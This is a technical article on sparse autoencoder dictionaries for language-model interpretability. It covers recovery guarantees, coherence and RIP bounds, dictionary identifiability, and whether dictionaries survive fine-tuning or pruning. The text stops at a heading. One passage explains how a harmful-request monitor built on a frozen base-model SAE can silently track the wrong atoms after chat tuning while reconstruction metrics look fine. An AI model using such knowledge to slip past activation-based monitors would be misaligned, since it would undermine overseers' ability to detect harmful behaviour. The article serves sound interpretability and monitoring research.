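# When sparse dictionaries survive small changes to a network: recovery guarantees, incoherence conditions and perturbation bounds

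## What does it mean for a sparse dictionary to survive a change to a network?

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions that researchers use to describe the internal states of a neural network. They write each state as a weighted sum of a few directions from the set, and hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as legal text or Python code. The mathematics comes from signal processing, where researchers asked when a signal has only one short description. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, adopted these tools. When developers fine-tune or compress a model and release the result, the existing dictionary still describes the network with its old weights.

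### Activations and superposition

At every layer, a language model represents each token of text (a word or a piece of one) as an activation, a vector h of d numbers. In Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, d is 1,152. The residual stream carries these vectors from layer to layer, with each layer adding to them, and researchers often apply dictionaries to the vectors in this stream.

The working assumption is that a network represents features of its input as directions in this space. Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. A layer can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions if some interference between them is tolerable, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this by training tiny networks to store five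 features in two dimensions. When features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposites, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours on a regular pentagon have a cosine of about 0.31, so one active feature makes each neighbour look about a third active. This interference is tolerable while features are rarely active together, but when several are, more than one combination can account for the same activation.

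Researchers dispute how much of this happens in real models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its standard evidence for superposition. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons in a model's MLP blocks (the layers that process each token separately) give as sparse a set of features as learned dictionaries do. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep per token to preserve its predictions. The share of neurons falls as models grow, but the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons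 as the smallest.

The dispute makes less difference to dictionaries than one might expect, because MLP neurons also provide one. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Together these vectors form a dictionary, typically with several times more columns than dimensions. Unlike learned dictionaries, this one keeps the same indices after fine-tuning, so each neuron can be matched to itself by number.

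### The sparse model

In symbols, the assumption is

h = Az + noise.

The matrix A is the dictionary. Its m columns a₁, …, aₘ are the atoms, and m is usually larger than d. The vector z is the sparse code. It has one coefficient per atom and is k-sparse, meaning that at most k coefficients are non-zero. The support is the set of atoms with non-zero coefficients. The noise term is the difference between the data and the weighted sum of atoms. For example, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes 768-dimensional activations of the language model Pythia-160M with 4,096 atoms and k = 40.

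That equation leads to two problems. In sparse coding, A is known and the task is to find a k-sparse code z that minimises ‖h − Az‖. Trying every support is infeasible at these sizes, so practitioners use approximations such as orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds the support one atom at a time. In dictionary learning, A is also unknown, and classical algorithms alternate between updating the codes and updating the atoms. Whether either problem has a unique solution depends on A and the data.

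Some ambiguity remains even under the best conditions. Shuffle the atoms and shuffle the coefficients to match, and Az stays the same. The same goes for flipping the sign of an atom together with its coefficient, or doubling an atom and halving its coefficient. For any permutation matrix P and any invertible diagonal matrix S,

Az = (APS)(S⁻¹P⁻¹z),

so no amount of data can fix order, sign or scale. A dictionary is identifiable if the data settle everything else.

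### Sparse autoencoders

The usual way to learn a dictionary for a language model is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with an encoder that estimates the code z in one pass and a decoder that reconstructs the activation h. The encoder computes u = W(h − b) + c, where the matrix W and the offsets b and c are learned, and then applies a rule that zeroes most of u to give z. The decoder returns ĥ = Az + b. SAE designs differ mainly in the zeroing rule and in what is penalised during training.

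| SAE | Coefficient of atom i | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | uᵢ if positive, otherwise 0 | ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of coefficients) |
| TopK | uᵢ if among the k largest, otherwise 0 | ‖h − ĥ‖² |
| JumpReLU | uᵢ if above a learned threshold θᵢ, otherwise 0 | ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (number of non-zero coefficients) |

The ReLU penalty reduces the size of every active coefficient as well as the number of them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this with TopK, which sets the number of active coefficients, k, directly and needs no penalty. They trained a dictionary of 16 million atoms on GPT-4. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, avoided it with JumpReLU, which sets coefficients below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

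The rules also respond differently to small changes in h, which matters for survival. A ReLU coefficient rises from zero and falls back to it continuously. A JumpReLU coefficient jumps from zero to θᵢ when uᵢ crosses the threshold. Under TopK, a small change can swap the order of two atoms near the cut-off, so that one coefficient drops to zero and the other jumps from zero to its full value.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that scale ambiguity lets an SAE with the ReLU penalty shrink its coefficients and lengthen its atoms to match, which lowers the penalty without improving anything. The standard fix is to hold every atom at length one. All three rules, as normally used, keep coefficients non-negative, which removes the sign ambiguity. Nelson and colleagues discuss a side effect of this constraint, which is that trained dictionaries often contain both an atom and its near-opposite.

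An SAE encoder only approximates the solution to the sparse coding problem, using a nearly linear map, and this approximation can itself cause instability. Nelson and colleagues generated synthetic data from a known random dictionary and trained several SAEs with a signed version of TopK, differing only in their random seed. The learned atoms agreed well between runs, with an average cosine of 0.935 after pairing, but the supports the encoders selected overlapped by only 0.487 on a scale from 0 to 1. Running orthogonal matching pursuit on the same learned dictionaries raised the overlap to 0.914.

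### What an update does to an activation

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, and full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and learns a correction to each as a product of two thin matrices. The correction therefore has a small rank r, and a rank of one or two can be enough where the full rank is 12,288. Pruning sets weights to zero to save memory. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compares magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, with Wanda, which scores each weight by its size times the typical strength of its input.

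Whatever the method, the dictionary meets it in the same form. The same text now produces an activation h′ in place of h. If a sparse model holds before and after, with h ≈ Az and h′ ≈ A′z′, then

h′ − h ≈ A(z′ − z) + (A′ − A)z′.

Part of the change in an activation comes from using the old atoms in different amounts, and the rest comes from the atoms themselves moving. A single activation gives only the sum of the two parts.

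### Three senses of survival

A frozen dictionary is one learned before the update and used afterwards without retraining. *Reconstruction survives* if the frozen SAE still reconstructs h′ closely. *Codes survive* if the frozen SAE gives nearly the same z for the same text before and after the update. *Atoms survive* if a relearned dictionary, obtained by training a fresh SAE on the updated network, contains the old directions up to order, sign and scale.

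A small change to an activation can replace every atom in its sparse code while leaving the reconstruction error unchanged. Suppose a dictionary has three unit-length atoms in a plane, a₁, a₂ and a₃, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. A TopK encoder with k = 1 computes the dot product of the activation h with each atom and keeps the largest. If h has length one and lies at 22 degrees, the encoder picks a₁ with coefficient 0.93, and the reconstruction misses 14 percent of the squared length. If fine-tuning then turns h by one degree, to 23, h moves by less than 2 percent of its length, but the encoder picks a₂ instead, with the same coefficient and the same reconstruction error.

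Allowing two atoms per code removes the error but makes it harder to tell whether the dictionary has survived. Any two of the three atoms span the plane, so any pair can rebuild every point exactly. The point (1, 1), for example, is both a₁ + a₃ and √2 · a₂. Fine-tuning could move activations anywhere in the plane and the best achievable error would still be zero. Three atoms rotated by 20 degrees would also rebuild every point exactly, so retraining to minimize error would not favor the original three.

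Codes can also survive when reconstruction does not. Suppose fine-tuning adds a component perpendicular to the plane of the three atoms. The dot products with the atoms do not change, so the codes stay the same, but the reconstruction misses the new component. It is also possible for the atoms to survive without the codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs to the same tolerance but picks different supports on a non-negligible share of inputs. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, and much of sparse coding theory is about ruling them out.

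### Measuring each kind

The standard measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the total squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² over many activations divided by the error from always predicting their mean. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than predicting the mean. Judging the effect of a change also requires the FVU on the unchanged network, because this starting value varies widely between dictionaries. Borobia and colleagues measured 0.011 for a published SAE on unpruned Gemma 3 1B and 0.267 for one on Gemma 2 2B. FVU also weights directions by their variance, so it can barely change when a faint but important feature is lost.

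For codes, the simplest measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of atoms active both before and after the change divided by the number active in at least one of the two codes. If both codes have 100 active atoms and share 50, IoU is only one third. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs with k = 100 to compare base models with their chat versions on tokens where the two activations differed most, and found IoU values between 0.1 and 0.5, or roughly 18 to 67 shared atoms out of 100. IoU ignores coefficient sizes, so an atom near the activation threshold counts as much as a dominant one. Nelson and colleagues therefore also report the distance between codes divided by their average length. In the one-degree example, IoU is 0 and this relative distance is √2, about 1.41.

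The two kinds of measure should be reported together. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports an FVU of 0.25 and a feature overlap of 0.78 for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its fine-tuning method penalises adding or removing atoms, so the overlap is probably higher than is typical of fine-tuning.

Comparing atoms takes one more step, because a relearned dictionary arrives in arbitrary order. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, pair the atoms of the two dictionaries one to one so as to make the total absolute cosine as large as possible, and then average:

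matched cosine similarity = (1/m) · max over pairings of Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ⱼ)|.

The absolute value removes differences in sign, and the cosine removes differences in scale. A value of 1 means the dictionaries are the same. A value of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees, so the match is weaker than it can seem.

The baseline here is the agreement between dictionaries from separate training runs on the unchanged network, and it can be low. Song and colleagues report about 0.80 between runs for TopK SAEs on language model activations. Borobia and colleagues count only atoms that are each other's nearest neighbour with a cosine of at least 0.7, and find that just 1.1 to 3.9 percent match between seeds on the same model. Their stricter count explains some of the gap. Training data may explain more, since they used activations from 1.5 million tokens, while Nelson and colleagues used 512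 million and got 0.813. Either way, a difference between a relearned dictionary and the old one is weak evidence that the network changed.

### What people reuse

People most often carry over the atoms' labels. To label an atom, someone inspects the texts that activate it and writes down what it seems to mean. Song and colleagues note that this work starts again with every new SAE if the atoms do not return. Other tools also use the atoms. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off an activation or its code, and a monitor might raise an alarm when one atom's coefficient passes a limit. Both depend on codes. Reconstruction is the check people find easiest to run after an update.

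Research uses frozen dictionaries in the same way. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and measures the resulting drift with SAEs trained on the original model. It argues that because the SAE stayed fixed, any change in its output reflects a shift in the representation. That is right, but a changed code is poor evidence of a *large* shift, since a one-degree shift was enough to replace the whole support in the plane.

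Galichin and colleagues give an example in which the difference would matter in practice. In Gemma 2 2B, they ranked the atoms of a frozen SAE by how much more strongly each responds to harmful instructions than to harmless ones, once on the base model and once on the chat model. Only 5 of the top 64 atoms appeared on both lists, though the prompts had different formats, which may explain part of the mismatch. Across the models they tested, the frozen SAEs lost only 7 to 8 percent in reconstruction quality on chat models and chat data. An engineer who checked only that figure would have had little reason to suspect that a harmful-request monitor built on the base model's list was tracking mostly the wrong atoms.

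## When does an activation have only one sparse code?

Suppose the dictionary A is known and an activation h equals Az exactly for some k-sparse code z. If another k-sparse code gives the same h, then h doesn't determine which atoms the network used, and the labels on the active atoms depend on which code the encoder returns. This could happen with the atoms at 0, 45 and 90 degrees in a plane because they are linearly dependent, with a₁ − √2 · a₂ + a₃ = 0. Every failure of uniqueness comes from a linear dependence among atoms, so whether all k-sparse codes are unique depends on the size of the smallest linearly dependent set.

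### Uniqueness from the spark

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, review the theory built on it. Its basic theorem is that a k-sparse code is unique if

k < spark(A)/2.

To prove it, suppose that two different k-sparse codes z and z′ give the same activation. Then A(z − z′) = 0, so the atoms on which the codes differ are dependent. There are at most 2k such atoms, fewer than the spark, which contradicts the definition of spark. The condition is also necessary for every k-sparse code to be unique. If some set of 2k or fewer atoms is dependent, a weighted sum of them equals zero, and moving half of the terms to the other side of that equation gives two k-sparse codes for the same activation.

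Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1. A generic dictionary reaches that maximum. If the entries of A are independent Gaussian numbers, the spark is d + 1 with probability one. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, note that almost every dictionary gives unique k-sparse codes once d is at least 2k. At d = 768, that covers codes with up to 384 active atoms. A generic dictionary then has spark 769, so if an activation has a 40-sparse code, any other exact code for it needs at least 769 − 40 = 729 active atoms.

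Requiring non-negative coefficients, as most SAEs do, can make sparse codes unique even where the theorem does not guarantee it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) represents red, green and blue by three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The spark is 3, so the theorem covers only k = 1. But the three vectors sum to zero, and every dependence among them is a multiple of that sum. Two codes for one point therefore differ by the same amount c in all three coefficients, and if both codes are non-negative, the larger one has all three colours active. Each point therefore has at most one non-negative code with two or fewer active colours. Non-negativity does not ensure this for the atoms at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, because their dependence has mixed signs and splits into two non-negative codes for the same point.

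### What the spark leaves out

A spark above 2k guarantees that two different k-sparse codes never give exactly the same activation, but they may give almost the same one. For example, three atoms in a plane at 0, 0.1 and 90 degrees have a spark of 3, as any three distinct directions in a plane do, so every code with one active atom is unique. But the first two atoms differ by less than 0.2 percent of their length, so a tiny error in h can change which of them the code uses.

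Random dictionaries have the same weakness when k is large. Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner, in *Compressed Sensing*, give the limits for Gaussian atoms. If u is a code of length one on a typical set of s atoms, then the squared length of Au lies roughly between (1 − √(s/d))² and (1 + √(s/d))². Two 40-sparse codes can differ on up to 80 atoms, and at d = 768 the lower limit for 80 atoms is 0.46, well above zero. For two 384-sparse codes, s can reach 768, where the lower limit is zero. The codes are still unique, but some pairs of codes that are far apart produce nearly identical activations.

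SAEs do not reconstruct activations exactly, so the uniqueness theorem applies only to the reconstruction ĥ = Az + b (after subtracting the offset b), which is a sparse sum by construction. The theorem does not rule out a quite different 40-sparse code that reconstructs h itself equally well. Ruling that out requires measuring how far the atoms are from being linearly dependent, and the size of the resulting error depends on that measure. The two usual measures are mutual coherence and the restricted isometry property.

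### Uniqueness from coherence

The mutual coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. Donoho and Elad, and Gribonval and Nielsen, published the standard guarantees based on it in 2003. A k-sparse code is unique if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

The proof uses the Gram matrix G = AᵀA. With atoms of length one, G has ones on its diagonal and the cosines between atoms everywhere else. Suppose that p atoms are dependent, so that some non-zero vector u on those atoms satisfies Gu = 0. Let uᵢ be its largest entry in absolute value. Row i of the equation reads

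uᵢ = −Σ Gᵢⱼuⱼ, summed over the other p − 1 atoms.

Each term on the right has absolute value at most μ|uᵢ|, so |uᵢ| ≤ (p − 1)μ|uᵢ|, and therefore p ≥ 1 + 1/μ. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and the theorem follows from the spark theorem. This argument is a case of Gershgorin's theorem, which states that every eigenvalue of a matrix lies in a disc centred on some diagonal entry, with radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. Here the discs have centre 1 and radius at most (p − 1)μ, so they exclude zero when p < 1 + 1/μ.

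The same inequality also guarantees that two practical algorithms find the code. One of them, orthogonal matching pursuit, starts with the atom whose dot product with h is largest in absolute value. Let z₁ be the coefficient in the true code that is largest in absolute value. The dot product of h with the atom for z₁ has absolute value at least |z₁|(1 − (k − 1)μ), because the other k − 1 active atoms can each reduce it by at most μ|z₁|. For an inactive atom, the absolute value is at most kμ|z₁|. The algorithm therefore starts with an active atom if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to the bound above. The remainder of h is still a weighted sum of the same k atoms, so the argument repeats until the code is complete.

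Basis pursuit instead looks for the code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients among all those with Az = h. This is a convex problem that standard solvers handle, and the ReLU SAE's penalty is the same sum. Any other solution is z + e with Ae = 0, and the row argument shows that no single entry of e can account for more than a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of the sum of e's absolute entries. If k is below the bound, the entries at the k active positions make up less than half of that sum. Moving from z to z + e then adds more outside the support than it can remove inside, so the sum of absolute coefficients increases. Tropp's *Greed is Good* gives a finer condition that works for both algorithms. It replaces k times the largest absolute cosine with the cumulative coherence, which is the largest sum of absolute cosines between one atom and k others. This helps when only a few pairs of atoms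 are close together.

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) restates the uniqueness theorem for features in language models, treating low coherence as what makes a feature identifiable from an activation. This is correct as a sufficient condition, but whether the condition is usable depends on how low μ can be when there are several times more atoms than dimensions.

### The numbers at SAE sizes

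There is a floor under μ, the Welch bound. The eigenvalues of G sum to m, the number of atoms, and at most d of them are non-zero, so their squares sum to at least m²/d. The squares of the eigenvalues also sum to the squares of all the entries of G, which come to at most m + m(m − 1)μ². Combining the two gives

μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that a dictionary reaches this floor only if all pairs of atoms have the same absolute cosine and the atoms cover all directions evenly. When m is much larger than d, the floor is close to 1/√d, so the coherence theorem covers at most about √d/2 active atoms in any dictionary.

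The Pythia-160M SAE has 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, so its coherence can be no lower than 0.0325, and (1 + 1/0.0325)/2 is just under 16. Even with the best possible arrangement of atoms, the theorem would cover codes with at most 15 active atoms, and this SAE's codes use 40.

Random atoms have a coherence μ well above the floor. The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036, which is close to the floor. But μ is set by the most extreme of 8.4 million pairs, which is typically a little over five standard deviations out, at about 0.19. The theorem then covers up to three active atoms, or two if the draw pushes μ above 0.2.

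A larger dictionary has the same problem, as the second column below shows for 65,536 atoms in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, with k = 100.

| | 4,096 atoms, d = 768 | 65,536 atoms, d = 2,304 |
|---|---|---|
| k in use | 40 | 100 |
| Lowest possible coherence | 0.0325 | 0.0205 |
| Largest k covered at that coherence | 15 | 24 |
| Typical coherence of random atoms | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Largest k covered for random atoms | 2 or 3 | 4 |
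| Largest k covered by the spark of a generic dictionary | 384 | 1,152 |

Training cannot close this gap, since the floor applies to every dictionary of that shape. An SAE with k = 40 may well have unique codes, but coherence cannot guarantee it. The bound also depends only on the closest pair of atoms. If one pair has a cosine of 0.95, the bound falls to 1.03, and the theorem covers only codes with one active atom. This limit applies even to codes that use neither atom of the pair.

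### The restricted isometry property

Coherence looks at atoms two at a time and assumes the worst about how pairs combine. The restricted isometry property (RIP) looks at whole sets. Its constant δₛ is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖z‖²

holds for every s-sparse z. A small δₛ means that any s atoms behave almost like perpendicular ones. The difference between two k-sparse codes is 2k-sparse, so δ₂ₖ is the constant that matters for telling them apart. Any value below 1 keeps two such codes from coinciding. In fact the left-hand inequality is enough for that, as Blanchard and colleagues point out.

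Basis pursuit needs more. Candès showed that if

δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414,

basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code exactly. Herman and Strohmer (2009), in *General Deviants*, use the version of this theorem for noisy data, in which the error of the recovered code is at most a constant times the noise. Later work raised the threshold in steps, through 0.472 and 0.497, until Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, proved that √2/2, about 0.707, is enough. They also showed that this value is the best possible: for any higher threshold there is a dictionary that meets it and a sparse code that basis pursuit gets wrong.

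The largest k this covers depends on how we bound δ. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) uses Gershgorin's theorem to bound the RIP constant in terms of coherence, giving δₛ ≤ (s − 1)μ. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions at the lowest possible coherence, this guarantees δ₂ₖ < 0.414 only up to k = 6, and δ₂ₖ < 0.707 only up to k = 11. Both limits are lower than the k = 15 that coherence gives directly.

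The RIP allows larger k for random dictionaries because one can bound δ without using coherence. For a fixed ratio of atoms to dimensions, k can then grow in proportion to d. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes the comparison for networks, noting that coherence certifies sparsities of order √d at best, while under suitable RIP conditions a constant multiple of k log(m/k) dimensions is enough.

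That constant is large. Blanchard and colleagues calculated it for Gaussian dictionaries and basis pursuit, using the best RIP conditions available to them. Even at the most favourable ratio of atoms to dimensions, their proof requires at least 317 dimensions per active atom. That allows k = 2 at d = 768 and k = 7 at d = 2,304, which is hardly better than coherence allows. Better proofs could improve on this, but not by enough to reach k = 40 at d = 768. For a *typical* set of 80 random atoms, the squared length of Au ranges from 0.46 to 1.75, so δ₈₀ is at least about 0.75, above even Cai and Zhang's threshold. Shrinking all the atoms by the same factor, which doesn't affect recovery, lowers the figure for a typical set to 0.58. That is still above 0.414, and δ₈₀ depends on the worst set, whose figure is at least as high.

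Basis pursuit also has guarantees that don't rely on the RIP. Blanchard and colleagues compare the RIP with Donoho's analysis, which uses the geometry of polytopes and guarantees recovery of every k-sparse code from as few as 5.9 dimensions per active atom. With four atoms per dimension, Donoho's limit is k ≈ 0.065d, or about 50 at d = 768. So for random dictionaries not much smaller than the Pythia one, a guarantee for every code reaches the sparsity that SAEs use. But it assumes Gaussian atoms and exact sparsity, and a trained dictionary has neither.

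### Why nobody can simply check

Computing the coherence of a trained dictionary takes one matrix product and a search for the largest entry. Its spark and δ₂ₖ are much harder to compute because they involve all sets of atoms of a given size, and 4,096 atoms have about 10¹⁷⁰ subsets of size 80.

Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, proved that computing the spark is NP-hard. An algorithm that did it efficiently for every matrix would also efficiently solve many problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. Their proof starts from one of these problems, deciding whether a graph contains q vertices that are all connected to each other. They turn the graph into a matrix with one column per edge, and add extra rows so that some q(q − 1)/2 columns form a minimal dependent set exactly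 when the graph has such a group of vertices. An efficient method for finding small dependent sets could therefore be used to find these groups efficiently.

Checking the RIP is also hard. *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) rescales an integer matrix and picks a δ so close to 1 that the matrix satisfies the RIP for sets of size K exactly when its spark exceeds K. Tillmann and Pfetsch separately prove the same result and show that computing the smallest valid δ is hard too.

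These results concern worst-case matrices, and the condition could be easier to check for a particular SAE. Showing that the condition fails is also easier than showing that it holds. Blanchard and colleagues describe local searches for badly behaved sets of columns. Finding one such set shows that δ is large, but finding none doesn't show that δ is small. The dictionary can also be designed so that the condition must hold. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this by constraining the decoder. It proves that, for every 2k-sparse u, the absolute entries of Au sum to at least a fixed positive multiple of the sum for u. Any 2k atoms are therefore linearly independent, so the spark is known to exceed 2k without being computed.

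### Why random dictionaries do better than the bounds

Bruckstein and colleagues compared the theorem's limit with how well algorithms recover sparse codes in practice. They drew a Gaussian dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions, generated activations from random sparse codes, and ran both orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit, with 100 trials for each number of active atoms. The coherence was 0.424, so the theorem covered only codes with one active atom. Both algorithms recovered codes reliably with up to 26 active atoms. The spark was 101, so codes remained unique with up to 50 active atoms.

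The coherence proof is so far off because it assumes that every active atom interferes as strongly as the worst pair in the dictionary, and always in the harmful direction. In a random dictionary, the cosines between atoms are mostly small and have random signs, so they largely cancel. With 40 active atoms at d = 768, each with coefficient 1, the proof allows for interference of up to 40 × 0.19 = 7.6 on an inactive atom, but the typical amount is √(40/768) ≈ 0.23.

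This also shows how matching pursuit finds the right atoms when a single pass would not. Across some 4,000 inactive atoms, the largest dot product with h is about 0.9. The active atoms have dot products centred on 1 with a spread of about 0.23, so the strongest is near 1.5 and the weakest near 0.5. No threshold separates the two groups, so an encoder that selects all the atoms at once makes mistakes. Matching pursuit only has to identify the strongest atom correctly before removing its contribution, which lowers the interference on all the others. This would explain why matching pursuit gave the more consistent supports in Nelson and colleagues' synthetic experiment.

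There are theorems for the typical case too. For basis pursuit with Gaussian atoms, Bruckstein and colleagues describe a sharp transition as the problem grows. Recovery almost always succeeds below a critical k and almost always fails above it, and when m is much larger than d the critical value is about

d / (2 ln(m/d)).

This gives roughly 230 active atoms for the smaller dictionary in the table and 340 for the larger. The first figure is probably too high, because five atoms per dimension is not "much larger", but both figures are several times the k in use.

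Ivanitskiy and colleagues analysed a single pass like an SAE encoder's, with each feature either on or off. If the dictionary is well spread and the features switch on independently, this pass finds the right support with high probability for up to order d/log m active features. Guaranteeing the right result for *every* support lowers the limit to order √d, the same scaling as the coherence bound. That bound is therefore low mostly because it has to cover the worst support.

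Whether a guarantee for typical supports is enough depends on which supports occur. The typical-case theorems assume that atoms active together are no more alike than any other pair, which may not hold for text. For example, features for Python keywords and for indentation are active on many of the same tokens. If training has also given them similar directions, their interference adds up, whereas in the random model it cancels.

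## When do activations determine the dictionary?

The theorems so far take the dictionary A as given, but an SAE has to learn it from activations h₁, …, h_N alone. Suppose each activation is hᵢ = Azᵢ for some k-sparse code zᵢ. Another dictionary B fits the same activations if there are k-sparse codes wᵢ with hᵢ = Bwᵢ. The activations determine A if every such B with m atoms is A with its atoms reordered and rescaled.

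A spark above 2k does not guarantee that the activations determine the dictionary. If there are at most m activations, another dictionary can use each activation as an atom, and then every code has one non-zero coefficient. The activations must also cover enough combinations of atoms. The theorems below differ mainly in how many activations they require and what they assume about the other dictionary.

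### Uniqueness without noise

Activations built from the same k atoms lie in the same k-dimensional subspace. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) used this to prove a uniqueness theorem in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*. Under their assumptions, k + 1 activations fit into a k-dimensional subspace only if they share a support, so all the subspaces can be identified from enough data. Two subspaces that share exactly one atom intersect in the line through that atom. The theorem requires k + 1 activations for every possible support, or (k + 1) · C(m, k) in total, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from m.

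It also requires the rival dictionary B to have a spark above 2k, each of B's codes to have exactly k non-zero coefficients, and each of B's supports to occur at least k + 1 times. Training an SAE does not enforce these conditions. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) removed them, so B can be any matrix with m columns. If A has a spark above 2k and the data contain k + 1 random codes for each support, the activations determine A with probability one. They also constructed a fixed set of k · C(m, k)² codes that works for every such A. Any algorithm that reconstructs these data with k-sparse codes has therefore found the original dictionary.

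A square dictionary, with d atoms in d dimensions, needs far less data. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) proved that for random sparse codes, on the order of d log d activations are enough to determine the dictionary. At d = 768, that is about 5,000 times an unspecified constant. If the columns of X are the activations and the columns of Z are their codes, then X = AZ, where A is the dictionary, and row i of Z lists the coefficients of atom i across the data set. Because A is invertible, the rows of X and the rows of Z span the same space. The rows of Z are the sparsest vectors in that space, since combining two rows whose non-zero entries are mostly in different places gives more non-zero entries. Another dictionary whose code matrix has equally sparse rows must therefore use the same rows. The argument fails when there are more atoms than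 dimensions, because the rows of X then span only d dimensions, and that space generally contains none of the rows of Z.

### Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem

Real activations never fit a sparse model exactly. Garfinkle and Hillar, whose theorem appeared in its final form in 2019, allow an error in every activation and bound how far the atoms of B can then be from those of A. Their bound uses a measure of how close the atoms are to being dependent:

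Lₛ(A) = the smallest value of ‖Az‖ / (√s · ‖z‖) over all non-zero s-sparse z.

Lₛ is positive exactly when every set of s atoms is linearly independent. For atoms of length one, s · Lₛ² equals 1 − δ, where δ is the smallest constant that satisfies the left-hand RIP inequality. For pairs, Lₛ depends only on the coherence μ: L₂ = √((1 − μ)/2). L₂ is 0.71 for perpendicular atoms and 0.16 if the closest pair has a cosine of 0.95.

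The theorem also requires the data to contain a suitable collection of supports, each with k atoms. Such a collection is a hypergraph, and it is r-regular if every atom belongs to exactly r supports. It has the *singleton intersection property* if, for every atom, the supports containing it have no other atom in common.

Nine atoms can be arranged in a three-by-three grid, with each row and each column as a support. Each atom belongs to one row and one column, so r = 2, and a row and a column share only one atom. Without the columns, the three atoms in a row would always appear together. The data would determine the three-dimensional space they span, but any three independent directions in it would fit equally well. Another suitable collection places m atoms around a circle and takes every run of k neighbours as a support. It has r = k and works for any k below m.

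The theorem assumes three things:

- The data contain an r-regular collection of supports with the singleton intersection property, and the atoms in any two of these supports are together linearly independent.
- For each support in the collection, the data contain more than (k − 1) · C(m′, k) codes on that support, any k of them linearly independent. Here m′ is the number of atoms in B.
- B has k-sparse codes with ‖Azᵢ − Bwᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i, and ε is below L₂(A)/C₁, where C₁ is a constant that depends on A, the supports and the codes.

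Then m′ is at least m. If m′ = m, some reordering and rescaling of B brings each of its atoms to within C₁ε of the corresponding atom of A. For atoms of length one, the cosine similarity between matched atoms is at least √(1 − C₁²ε²), which is 0.8 when C₁ε = 0.6.

The codes agree too if A has a spark above 2k and ε is below L₂ₖ(A)/C₁. After the same reordering and rescaling, the absolute differences between the two codes for an activation sum to at most

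ε · (1 + C₁‖z‖₁) / (L₂ₖ(A) − C₁ε),

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients of the true code.

The atoms can be identifiable even when the spark of A is too small. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with k = 2, five perpendicular atoms and a sixth equal to a₁ + a₃ + a₅, so the activation a₁ + a₃ has a second code, a₆ − a₅. But if the six atoms sit in order around a circle and only neighbours are active together, a₁ and a₃ never form a support, and the theorem still guarantees that all six atoms are identifiable.

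The proof starts with the pigeonhole principle. B has C(m′, k) possible supports, so among more than (k − 1) · C(m′, k) codes on one support of A, at least k must share a support in B. The k corresponding activations span the subspace of the support in A and lie close to the subspace of the support in B, so the two subspaces nearly coincide. The subspaces of all supports that contain a given atom of A intersect only in the line through that atom. The matching subspaces in B must intersect in a nearby line through a single atom of B.

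### The one-atom case

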